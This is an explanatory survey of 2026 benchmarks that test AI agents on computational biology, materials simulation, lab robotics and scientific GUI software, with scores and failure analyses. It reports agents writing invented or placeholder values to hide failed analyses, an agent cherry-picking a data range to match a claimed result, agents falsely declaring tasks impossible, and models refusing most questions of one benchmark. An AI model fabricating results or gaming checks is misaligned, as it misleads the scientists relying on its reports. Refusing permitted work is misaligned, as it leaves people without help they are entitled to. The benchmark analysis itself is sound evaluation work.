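*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much longer jobs. Each of its 20 tasks covers the computational work of one published biology study. The agent starts from the raw data, 67 GB on average, and must produce 4 to 14 output files that match the study's own. The benchmark has 138 of these files in total.

In one task, the agent analyses RNA sequences from normal nematode worms and from two strains with a mutation in the gene *tcer-1*. It measures how active each gene is and finds the genes whose activity differs in the mutants. It also analyses the worms' small RNAs, short molecules that regulate genes, and then combines the two analyses to find coordinated changes. An error in the first tables can affect every later file.

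A program compares each output file with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it calculates three numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

score = row F1 × column F1 × concordance

The F1 scores, defined earlier for tool choice, penalise missing and extra genes or samples. Concordance measures how closely the values agree. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if all the agent's values are twice as large as the correct ones. A file passes if it scores at least 0.80, a threshold Koch and colleagues based on expert ratings. This is fairly strict because the three measures are multiplied together, so a file that scores 0.92 on each gets only 0.78 and fails.

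The agent's score for each study is the share of files that pass, and the overall score is the average over the 20 studies. A study with four files therefore counts as much as one with 14.

Each prompt also specifies the programs to use, their settings, the groups to compare and the rules for filtering the data. Koch and colleagues included this guidance because an agent that chose a different but equally valid method would produce a different file and fail. BixBench3 therefore tests whether an agent can carry out an analysis that a scientist has already planned, but not whether it can choose a sensible analysis or recognise which questions are worth asking.

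### Scores by data size and number of steps

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score of the 13 models, 0.48. Kimi K3 scored 0.47, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 0.00. The order of the top four means little because each model tried each study only once. Even if all 138 files were independent, a score near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.08.

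Claude Opus 5 came seventh with 0.41, largely because it broke the rules for output files in three studies. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own, and the grader treated those columns as missing. Without these three studies, Opus 5 would have scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.458. A colleague could have fixed the column names in a minute, but other software that expected those names would also have failed to find them.

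The table shows average scores across all 13 models.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw data under 50 GB | 0.37 |
| Raw data 50–100 GB | 0.34 |
| Raw data over 100 GB | 0.10 |
| Files one step from the raw data | 0.30 |
| Files two steps from the raw data | 0.44 |
| Files three or more steps from the raw data | 0.24 |

The drop above 100 GB is large, but 20 studies are too few to separate the effect of data size from the effect of subject. Models also did worse on neuroscience and cell biology than on microbiology or immunology, and some kinds of experiment produce much more data than others.

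Files two steps from the raw data passed most often. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over long analyses, but this doesn't explain why files one step from the raw data passed less often than those at two. One possible reason is that the first step produces very large tables, which can differ from the published ones in many small ways. A list of the genes that changed may still be correct when the underlying counts are slightly off. The decline at three or more steps fits the accumulating-error explanation better, although the files at each distance also come from different mixes of studies.

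### Cost and types of failure

An average attempt took 6.8 hours, 695 turns of the loop and 102 million tokens. Most of those tokens came from the model rereading the same text at every turn. The average attempt cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525. At the average cost, the 260 attempts would have come to about $11,000, which may be why there were no repeats.

Spending more did not reliably raise scores. The average cost per study ranged from $0.35 for the cheapest model to $129.14 for the most expensive, but the best scores came at intermediate levels of time and token use. Kimi K3 cost about 58% less than other models with similar scores.

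To find out why attempts failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each one and choose from ten failure types. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as attempts overall to stop before writing all the files, and about twice as likely to repeat nearly the same failing command without diagnosing the problem. Of the 65 highest-scoring attempts, only one stopped early and none kept repeating a failing command. Low-scoring attempts also more often failed to set up the software or left out some of the data.

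Some agents wrote invented or placeholder values into the output files, either openly or to hide a failed analysis. This was also more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. A missing file scores zero, and a file of invented numbers will almost always fail too. For a scientist, though, the invented file is far worse, because it may go unnoticed and end up in a paper. BixBench3 requires agents to disclose failed steps and substitutions in a separate methods file, but what they write there does not affect the score.

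Models with more recorded failures had much lower scores. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 had access to each attempt's score while looking for failures and may have searched harder for problems in low-scoring attempts.

### GeneBench-Pro and simulated data

BixBench3 avoids disputes over method by prescribing one. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, instead leaves the choice of method to the agent and uses simulated data so that only one answer is defensible. For each of its 129 problems, mostly in genetics, the agent gets messy data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate.

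Real data would make such problems hard to mark. Competent analysts often make different reasonable choices, such as where to set a quality cutoff, and get different results. Suppose a competent analyst has a 10% chance at each step of making a choice the test's designer did not consider. After six steps, only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, of sound analyses would match the stored answer. The benchmark would look difficult even if the agents made no mistakes.

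Li and Ho first write a program that generates the data, so they know every cause and every defect in it. They then run the correct analysis on the generated files and store the result. This result is the best estimate that the files support, which can differ from the value used to generate them. If a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and 53 come up heads, the right estimate from those tosses is 53%, and an agent should not lose marks for failing to answer 50%. Finally, they run plausible but wrong analyses to check that these give clearly different answers. They also check that small changes in a quality cutoff do not affect the mark.

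One problem concerns DRX1, an invented gene for an inherited disease. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy. The agent has to estimate the chance that a person who tested negative is nevertheless a carrier, and then the risk for a couple. If *f* is the share of carriers in the population, *s* is the share of carriers the test detects, and the test never gives a false positive, then

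P(carrier | negative) = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *f*)

With an invented *f* of 20%, a test that detects 80% of carriers leaves a risk of 4.8%, and one that detects 95% leaves a risk of 1.2%. The DRX1 test misses one type of mutation more often in people of African ancestry, so an agent that calculates a single detection rate for everyone will seriously underestimate the risk for this group. The agent must also exclude harmless look-alike mutations and use the carrier rate among all potential partners, including untested ones. An error in any of these decisions makes the final answer wrong, even if the remaining arithmetic is correct.

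A known answer can be wrong if the analysis that produced it was flawed. Outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems and found several errors, including a reference solution that implemented a standard method incorrectly. Li and Ho corrected or redesigned the affected problems, and withdrew two. The other 47 problems in the benchmark had no outside review, so some may contain similar errors. Simulated data are also smaller and better documented than many real datasets.

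### Scores when the agent must choose

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at launch in June 2026, and its more expensive Pro version solved 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%, the best result for a model from another company. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model when the company began building an earlier version of the benchmark, scored below 5%, according to its *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). The reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

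Each problem has between 3 and 13 decisions that can change the answer, with a median of six. Errors compound as they do in database queries, so a model that got each of six decisions right 81% of the time would solve only about 28% of problems. Real results are more uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of its attempts, up to ten per problem, on 46% of the problems, and it solved 30% of the problems at least half the time.

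The score also depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to reason. Given the same files and packages, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.7% of the problems with reasoning set to "none" and 28.7% at the maximum setting. Access to software helped little when the model did not do the reasoning needed to choose an analysis.

Li and Ho argue that models often detect a problem in the data but don't adjust the analysis to account for it. In one example, the agent had to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both corrected for differences between measurement plates. GPT-5.6 Sol then found that two fragments responded to the variant differently from the rest and excluded them, while GPT-5.5 averaged all six.

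This may be a common pattern, but the evidence comes from selected examples in which models summarised their own work. GPT-5.5 does not mention the two odd fragments in its summary, so it may never have noticed them. Lex Flagel, an outside reviewer, had the impression that most agents failed because they were not cautious enough about irregularities in the data. That could mean the agents missed the irregularities or that they noticed and ignored them, and the two problems would need different remedies.

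In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 37.1% for that model. The same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, higher than its June score, so the new model leads by 4.8 points. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's June score would nearly double the apparent improvement. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable models because they refused most of the questions. Astra's score was still far from saturating the benchmark, which OpenAI had said in June might happen by the end of the year.

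### Terminal-Bench-Science

Agents improved much faster on another new test. Terminal-Bench, a project known for its tests of programming agents, released Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026. It has 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. The tasks include simulations and mathematical proofs as well as data analysis. Separate tests check the files, code or proofs the agent produces. In one task, the agent uses satellite images and a written protocol to classify how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained.

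Claude Opus 5 had the best score on Terminal-Bench-Science at launch, 30.0%. By late September, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%.

Some of this rise probably comes from how the Terminal-Bench organisers chose the tasks. They wanted a set of which the best models could complete only 10% to 20% at release, and reviewers rejected tasks that existing models already solved easily. This lowered the scores of the models used for the selection, mainly Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not those of newer models. Even so, GPT-6 Astra completed about two thirds of a set that the previous leaders mostly failed, which is a real and large improvement.

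GPT-6 Astra completed 80.4% of attempts at the mathematical tasks, compared with 59.6% in the life sciences and 58.8% in the physical sciences. These figures are rough because each field had at most 19 tasks.

Scores for the same model also vary between publishers. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 52.6%, while Snorkel AI lists it at 40%. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce, and its cause is unclear. For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures are 64.6% and 68.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The leaderboard also uses different harnesses for different models, such as Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Anthropic's models.

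### Weak analysis or too little disk space

Only a test that includes files can show whether an agent can handle a large dataset, recover from a failed command or change its plan after an odd result. However, agents can also fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with science.

BixBench3's agents worked on a computer with 32 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and 500 GB of disk space, for at most 24 hours or 5,000 messages. The largest dataset is 241 GB. Sequencing data usually come in compressed files, so a fully unpacked copy would probably not fit on the disk. An agent could avoid this by processing one sample at a time and deleting intermediate files, as good data analysts know how to do. But a scientist with the same problem might get a bigger disk. The low scores on large datasets therefore reflect both poor planning and limits the testers chose.

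The recorded failure types do not show whether an agent ran out of time. "Premature termination", for example, covers both agents that did and agents that wrongly declared themselves finished. The average attempt used less than a third of the available time, so most attempts probably did not run out of time, but many of those with the largest datasets may have.

Two further experiments would help explain the low scores. Testers could rerun the large studies on a bigger computer with a longer time limit. If scores rose sharply, the original limits had caused the low scores. Testers could also give the agent the correct output of the first step and ask for only the later ones. If the agent did well, it could do the later analysis and had mainly struggled to process the raw data.

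GeneBench-Pro already provides some evidence, because these limits hardly apply to it. Its agents have no internet access, but its problems do not depend on special software or very large files. Li and Ho set no overall time limit and excluded the fewer than 1% of attempts that ended in technical or formatting errors. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about seven in ten attempts. Disk space and time cannot explain those failures, so choosing and adjusting an analysis must be a separate weakness.

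Reviewers of Terminal-Bench-Science run a reference solution before they accept a task, which confirms that the task can be done in the environment provided. An agent may still run out of time or memory, but a better-planned solution would have stayed within the limits.

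## Simulation packages in chemistry and materials science

The agents in the previous section mostly started from data they were given. Materials scientists often have to generate their own data by simulating the atoms in a crystal, a liquid or a surface. These simulations can take hours or days, unlike a PHREEQC run. Testers have handled the long run times in different ways, and their choices affect what the scores mean.

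### Density functional theory and molecular dynamics

Density functional theory (DFT) calculates how the electrons in a material are arranged and the energy of that arrangement. Tracking how every electron affects every other is impractical for all but the smallest systems, so DFT works with the electron density, the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. The program guesses a density, solves for the density that would result from it, and repeats until the density stops changing. Scientists use the result to predict, for example, whether a compound is stable or conducts electricity. Two common DFT codes are VASP (the Vienna Ab initio Simulation Package) and Quantum ESPRESSO.

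Molecular dynamics (MD) follows how atoms move over time. In its usual form it ignores the electrons and uses a formula, called an interatomic potential, that gives the energy *V* of any arrangement of atoms. The force on atom *i* at position **q**<sub>i</sub> is then

**F**<sub>i</sub> = −∂*V*/∂**q**<sub>i</sub>

Dividing the force on an atom by its mass gives its acceleration. The program moves every atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. MD can handle far more atoms than DFT, but the potential limits its accuracy. Materials scientists often use LAMMPS, and GROMACS is more common for proteins and other biological molecules.

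### From structure to result

Suppose a scientist wants a crystal's band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. With VASP, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Build a structure, which is a list of the atoms and their positions.
2. Choose the method, such as how to approximate the electrons' effects on each other and whether to allow for magnetism.
3. Write the input files. VASP needs the atoms' positions, the numerical settings, a grid that controls how finely it samples the electrons' states, and a pseudopotential for each element, which simplifies the inner electrons.
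4. Run three calculations in order. The first lets the atoms settle into their best positions, the second finds the electron density, and the third finds the energies that electrons can have.
5. Check convergence, meaning that each calculation settled on an answer and that finer settings would hardly change it.
6. Read the band gap from the output.

Each calculation depends on the one before, and a single VASP job can run for over 10 hours even on an H100 graphics processor, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDFT*. Finer settings make a calculation more accurate but require more computation, and many studies don't need the extra accuracy. *TritonDFT* (2026) therefore tests agents at three levels of accuracy.

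An MD study has similar stages. The scientist lets the atoms settle, brings them to the right temperature and pressure, and then starts the run that produces the data. The analysis also involves choices. For example, to find the temperature at which a material turns glassy, scientists plot density against temperature, fit two straight lines and see where they cross. The answer depends on which parts of the plot they fit the lines to.

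Some mistakes produce wrong results without stopping the program. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, in which a time step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the run but one of 3 femtoseconds silently corrupts the results.

### Three answers to the cost

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing tests by how they deal with computationally demanding simulations. Some exclude them, such as CORE-Bench, which asks agents to regenerate published results and uses only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. This limit keeps the computation per attempt low but rules out much of materials science.

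Other tests rerun the simulations in every attempt, which keeps the research realistic but multiplies the computation needed. The third option is to run each simulation once, in advance, and test agents on the work before and after it. MDArena does this for MD studies of biological molecules, and CompMat-Bench does it for materials.

### Rerunning published work

The main example of rerunning is AutoMat, which Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* AutoMat has 85 claims from 10 papers. The agent gets a claim, the paper it comes from and sometimes code or data, and has to produce evidence for or against the claim. Each attempt can use up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours. If all five agents had used their full allowance on every claim, the test would have taken about 2.9 million core-hours (85 × 5 × 96 × 72).

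A language-model judge scored each attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a procedure written by experts. Huang and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, at 53% of the claims, and GPT-5.4 in Codex had the lowest, at 23%. The agents did much better when they had the study's own code, models or data. When they had to rebuild the procedure mainly from the paper, every agent except Opus had a success rate near zero.

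Huang and colleagues also had Opus read the papers and files without running anything. It identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims, though many of the claims state their result. For 28 claims, the judge found that Opus understood the claim well but described the method or its settings poorly.

Some of the failures would have happened even with more computing time. One agent noticed that its input files were for a different simulation from the one in the claim, and gave up after less than nine minutes. Another needed pseudopotential files for bromine, caesium and lead. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent assumed the other two were as well, searched for files that did not exist and declared the task impossible.

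A success can also be doubtful. One claim was that a model predicted alloy phases with about 0.89 accuracy within a certain temperature range. The agent did not know which column of the data held the temperature, so it tried several ranges in a plausible column and kept the one whose accuracy was closest to the claimed value. The result was 0.8894, and the judge gave it a 4.

*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 molecular dynamics problems in LAMMPS or GROMACS. The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, fully solved 21% of the easy problems and less than 10% of the harder ones. On a sample of the problems, human experts got 87 of 95 quantities right.

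However, the agents had only five minutes plus three times the length of the reference simulation. On easy problems, Codex started a simulation in 98% of its attempts but reported an answer in only 37%. More than half of those answers were right, so its low score came mostly from attempts that produced no answer. On hard problems, it reported an answer in 24% of its attempts and a correct one in 4%. About five in six of its answers were therefore wrong, so the time limit was clearly not the only problem.

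Rerunning also lets testers check that a simulation took place. *DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 200 Quantum ESPRESSO tasks and scored an attempt zero if the program had not completed every required calculation. This rule zeroed 1.6% of attempts, most of which had answers that looked right. The check was sometimes too strict, and six attempts with perfect results scored zero because the agent had named the wrong log file.

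Liu and colleagues also compared an agent with only four general tools, such as running commands and writing files, to one with specialised tools, domain knowledge and a checking step. On a fixed set of 100 tasks, the specialised setup raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score from 0.71 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 0.88 with that setup.

On the hardest tasks, which ask how a crystal responds to stretching and shearing, the package raised DeepSeek's score from 0.18 to 0.40 but left Opus's at about 0.6. DeepSeek's own analysis code had repeatedly reversed the sign of the stress, a mistake Opus had not made. The gap between specialised and general tools used to be larger. In *MDCrow* (2025), an agent with over 40 molecular dynamics tools completed 72% of its tasks, compared with 28% for a model that had only Python and the necessary packages.

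### CompMat-Bench's design

To build CompMat-Bench, Zhang and colleagues searched 1,912 articles from early 2026 and chose 14 studies, plus an earlier one they used as a pilot. They divided each study into steps and reproduced 65 of the steps. Thirty needed a computing cluster, and the other 35 ran within minutes on one machine.

This gave 94 tasks. In 30 of them, the agent writes the input files for a computationally demanding simulation. In 29, it analyses output that Zhang and colleagues had already computed. In the other 35, it runs a light calculation itself. The tasks involve 12 scientific codes, most often VASP.

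A fixed-rule grader marks the answers, and a task passes only if every check succeeds. The checks allow for reasonable differences. Raising the cutoff, an important DFT setting, makes the result more accurate, so the grader accepts any value above a minimum. It also accepts a crystal structure whose atoms have all shifted together, because this is physically the same crystal. Most calculated results must be within 10% of the reference.

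Zhang and colleagues then varied the difficulty in two ways. The first was to remove guidance on method from the prompt. One task is to work out how well vibrations pass from silicon into germanium. The full prompt names the mathematical method and explains how to decide which vibrations count as travelling. The reduced prompt omits this but still defines the quantities to report and the required accuracy. Forty-two of the 94 tasks had no such guidance to remove, so only 52 have a reduced version.

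Zhang and colleagues also made tasks longer by linking steps from the same study into eight workflows of three or four stages. In one, the agent builds two stacked atomic layers and lets the atoms settle, calculates the electric charge that the strain produces, and then works out how that charge affects electrons. In each workflow, the agent runs all the simulations itself, without precomputed results, within five hours on a 128-core computer. The grader checks only the final result.

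### Where strong and weak agents fall

The nine models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of single tasks with full guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, passing 92 of 94. Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest, mainly because it failed to finish 34 tasks within the one-hour limit. When it had two and a half hours for those tasks, its overall score rose to 91.5%.

Seven models took the test under all four conditions. The table shows their pass rates in percent. The single-task columns cover the 52 tasks that have both kinds of prompt, and each workflow figure comes from 24 runs, three per workflow.

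| Model | Single, full guidance | Single, reduced | Workflow, full guidance | Workflow, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 88 | 92 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 | 83 | 79 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65 | 60 | 67 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62 | 60 | 54 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 54 | 42 | 50 |

For the top three models, a longer task or less guidance made little difference alone, but the combination lowered their pass rate. Together, they passed 70 of 72 workflow runs with full guidance and 60 of 72 with reduced guidance. This is stronger evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 92% to 75%, which is only four runs and could be chance. Without the guidance, the agent has to work out the method for each stage, and an early mistake carries through to the end.

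The same effect is stronger in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its score fell by 7 points with reduced guidance and 11 with longer tasks, but by 36 with both.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had already fallen to 42% on guided workflows. It scored 50% with less guidance, but that is only two more successful runs, so it does not show that guidance hurt. The weaker models often failed because they ran out of time. This happened in 11 of DeepSeek's 26 failed workflow runs and in most of Qwen3.8-Max's.

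### Writing inputs without running the program

The agents did worst on the 30 tasks that required writing input files for a simulation without running it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23 of these tasks and 62 of the other 64. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 21 and 63, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 11 and 51.

Zhang and colleagues classified the failures of these three models. In 18 single-task failures, the agent used the software wrongly, for example by writing an input that the program could not read. All 18 were in input-writing tasks, where the agent saw no error message. The models had no such failures in their workflows, where they ran the programs and could correct an input that failed. Most of their workflow failures were scientific errors.

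One LAMMPS task shows how this happens. The agent has to prepare a simulation of a layer of tungsten disulfide (WS<sub>2</sub>) on a layer of tungsten diselenide (WSe<sub>2</sub>). There are only three elements, but the simulation has six atom types, because LAMMPS can treat atoms of the same element as different types. The line that sets the force between the layers must give an element name for each type. If the first three types belong to one layer and the last three to the other, it needs a list such as

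`W S S W Se Se`

The agents had the LAMMPS manual, but it does not state this rule. Its example has two atom types and therefore two names. GPT-5.6 Sol (in two harnesses), Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all copied the pattern and gave two names instead of six. When Zhang and colleagues ran the task five more times with each model, all 15 attempts contained the same mistake. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove an error that every model makes by following the same incomplete example.

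A no-tool score would count this as a failure to set up the simulation. A working scientist would probably get an error message within seconds, count the atom types and fix the line. The agents may have been able to do the same, since Zhang and colleagues list LAMMPS among the programs agents could run during single tasks. But the task asked only for the input files, and the agents apparently did not test them.

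The comparison between single tasks and workflows is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of software access. Workflows contain different tasks, allow more time and are scored only on the final result, so mistakes that the agent corrects along the way aren't counted. Software errors are also most likely in tasks that consist of writing software inputs. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max together made three such errors in their workflows, so running the program does not prevent all of them.

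*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026), a small study of underground carbon dioxide storage, comes closer to a controlled test. Taverniers and colleagues introduced three defects, such as a reference to a missing component, into working inputs for the simulator GEOS, then ran identical copies with and without automatic repair. Without repair, all three simulations stopped. With it, a language model used the simulator's error messages to fix each defect with one small edit, and inputs that already worked stayed unchanged. But the researchers chose defects they expected the system to repair, so the study does not show how often error messages help in general.

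Another test measured how much documentation helps. Without it, 5 of 20 generated input files had a valid format. With documentation, worked examples and construction instructions, all 20 did, but none produced an acceptable simulation. Some had the wrong starting conditions or well settings, for example. The files passed only after ordinary code calculated those values and corrected the files' structure.

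In another CompMat-Bench task, the agent prepares a VASP calculation for the same two layers. All four agents left out a correction for the weak attraction that holds the layers together. VASP runs without this correction and would probably have given a plausible but wrong structure. Access to a simulator therefore helps much more with mistakes in the input's form than with mistakes in the physics.

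Testers could let agents check the form of their inputs without running full simulations. *MDAgent2* (2026) describes a tool that runs LAMMPS briefly and reports whether the script works. Testers could measure the effect of error messages directly by giving agents such a tool for half of their attempts at the input-writing tasks.

### Do single tasks predict workflows?

Running all 94 single tasks takes a typical model about 75 core-hours, while the 24 workflow runs under one condition take about 3,300. Neither figure includes the simulations that Zhang and colleagues ran in advance.

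To see whether the cheap test predicts the expensive one, they ranked the seven models on each. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. With full guidance on both tests, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93. With reduced guidance, ρ is 0.92.

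This correlation is high, but it is based on only seven models, which fall into two groups. On the full set of guided single tasks, four models passed 84 to 91 and three passed 62 to 64. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between these groups. Within the weaker group, Qwen3.8-Max narrowly beat GLM-5.3 on single tasks but did worse on workflows.

The ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost equally well on the guided single tasks, passing 85 and 84 of them, but scored 75% and 54% on workflows with reduced guidance. Single tasks are an easy way to screen out weak models, but they are a poor guide to how reliably a good one will complete a whole study.

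### What precomputed tests leave out

Precomputing works because most materials codes have fixed input formats, so a program can check an input file without running it. The grader can still reject a correct answer that its designers did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues fixed several such cases and warn that others may remain. Experts also prepare the inputs for precomputed outputs, so an agent analysing those outputs does not have to deal with the results of its own poor choices, as it would in a workflow.

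Even the workflows with reduced guidance specify what to calculate. Zhang and colleagues chose the studies and the steps, so the agent never has to decide which material is worth studying, whether a simulation can answer the question, or when an unexpected result deserves a new line of research. They also left out studies whose main contribution is a new idea, because such studies have no fixed result to check. With GPT-6.2 Astra already passing 92 of the 94 guided single tasks, they plan to add more workflows and more tasks with reduced guidance.

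## Laboratory instruments and graphical software

When a simulation fails, an agent can correct the input file and start again. In a laboratory, it can't undo a wrong command, which may waste scarce material or damage the equipment, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. A faster computer also can't shorten the time an experiment takes.

### How text moves a robot

A language model controls an instrument by writing either code or a protocol, which is a list of steps such as moving 50 microlitres of liquid from one tube to another. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system in which software checks that the protocol is valid and sends each command to the right machine. A driver program that people have reviewed then makes the machine carry out the step. The measurements go back to the language-model agent, which uses them to write the next protocol. A researcher can approve or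 change each step before it runs.

The driver acts as a wrapper, so the agent can do only what someone has programmed in advance. *LabEvolver* (2026) introduces an agent for robotic laboratory work and acknowledges that the agent's dependence on human-written skills and safety rules may limit it in unfamiliar operations.

The best-known early case is Coscientist, published by Boiko and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. It connected GPT-4 to web and documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) summarises. In the main demonstration, its task was to carry out two palladium-catalysed couplings, which are standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules. It looked up suitable conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. The code first used a wrong command for the module that heats and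 shakes the samples, which the agent corrected after reading the robot's manual. People prepared the reagents and moved the plates by hand. Chemical analysis found both products. The demonstration showed that GPT-4 could plan the reactions and write and correct the code to run them, but two reactions are too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

### Operating an atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a very fine tip across a surface to map its shape. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni et al., 2025) tested four models on 100 tasks with a real microscope. One agent controlled the microscope by searching its documentation and writing a Python script for each stage of the scan, and another analysed the images. About a third of the tasks did not need the first agent.

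GPT-4o had an error rate of 29%, compared with 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% for Llama 3.3 and 67% for GPT-3.5. On tasks that needed only the documentation, GPT-4o scored 88% and Claude scored 85%. GPT-4o scored 33% on tasks that needed only image analysis, and Claude did worse than GPT-4o on all the tasks that went beyond documentation. Claude had consistently led earlier tests of materials knowledge without tools, so those scores were a poor guide to which model could run the experiment. Mandal and colleagues got similar results when they connected Claude to the microscope through a second framework, so a fault in the first framework is unlikely to explain Claude's performance.

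These models are now very old. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification* (2026) reports a larger test of 105 combinations of model, tools and settings on 53 tasks, and warns that a good pass rate may not carry over to new tasks. Choosing the best of 105 combinations also favours those that scored well by chance on these tasks.

### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) is unusually open about luck of this kind. GPT-5 had to improve a method for joining two pieces of DNA into a ring and getting the ring into bacteria. In each of five rounds, it proposed 8 to 10 changes to the joining step. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and returned the best results to the model. GPT-5 also proposed 13 changes to the step that gets the ring into bacteria, all in a single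 round. The prompts were fixed, and the scientists gave no advice beyond answering clarifying questions.

The best joining reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one. The best change to the second step, spinning the bacteria down and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA, gave a 36-fold improvement. Together they produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA, with most of the gain coming from the simpler change to the second step. The new joining reaction added two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, no laboratory method had used together. When the scientists left out one or both proteins, the yield fell.

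In the first screen, the scientists ran each of the 44 joining reactions only once. Even if none of them had any effect, random error with standard deviation σ would put the best of the 44 measurements about 2.2σ above the baseline on average. When the scientists retested the top eight, many of the improvements shrank. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats.

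A robot also ran the standard method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. With either method, it produced about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did. Reporting only the improvement ratios would have hidden this difference, because they were similar, at 2.13-fold with the robot and 2.39-fold by hand.

Later, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system tested, over six rounds, more than 36,000 recipes for making protein without living cells, and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% from the previous best. A conventional search through that many recipes might also have found savings, so measuring GPT-5's contribution would require comparing it with such a search on the same equipment.

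### Seven models in two laboratories

A test called AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam) compares models on the same equipment. Its organisers connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore through one harness and ran 4,079 real experiments. In the main tasks, an agent mixed liquids to match a target colour and usually had 12 tries.

With four ingredients, the agents met the strict target in 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and in 15 runs in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 on optimisation in simulation and 16.5 on real equipment. Some of that gap may come from measurement noise that would also stop a good chemist from meeting the target, so a human score would help in interpreting it.

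The organisers also introduced a hidden pipetting error partway through some runs. The agents got back to the target in 12 of those 20 runs. Gemini, which had the best optimisation score on real equipment, failed in all three of its runs. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the same inconsistency but dismissed it as noise.

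*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) adds a comparison with a conventional method, though only in simulation. Agents ran four greenhouse compartments for a year, choosing what climate to try and when to take measurements. Three low-cost models finished clearly below Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. The agents planted in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted, and an agent gains little from an instrument if it doesn't use the measurements.

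### Software built for a screen

Developers built many scientific programs for people who draw, point and judge by eye. Chemists draw molecules in ChemDraw with a mouse, and pathologists examine tissue images in QuPath. A programming interface would be extra work for developers and of little use to most of these users, so an agent may have to use the graphical interface as they do.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests this with 146 tasks and 12 models. Besides ChemDraw and QuPath, the programs include ASKCOS for planning syntheses, SAS and R for statistics, OpenFOAM and ANSYS for physical simulation, and QGIS for maps. The agent gets a new screenshot at each step, and most tasks allow 100 steps. The table shows the average score, including partial credit, for the four best models.

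| Model | All tasks | Chemistry | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | 44% | $6.50 |
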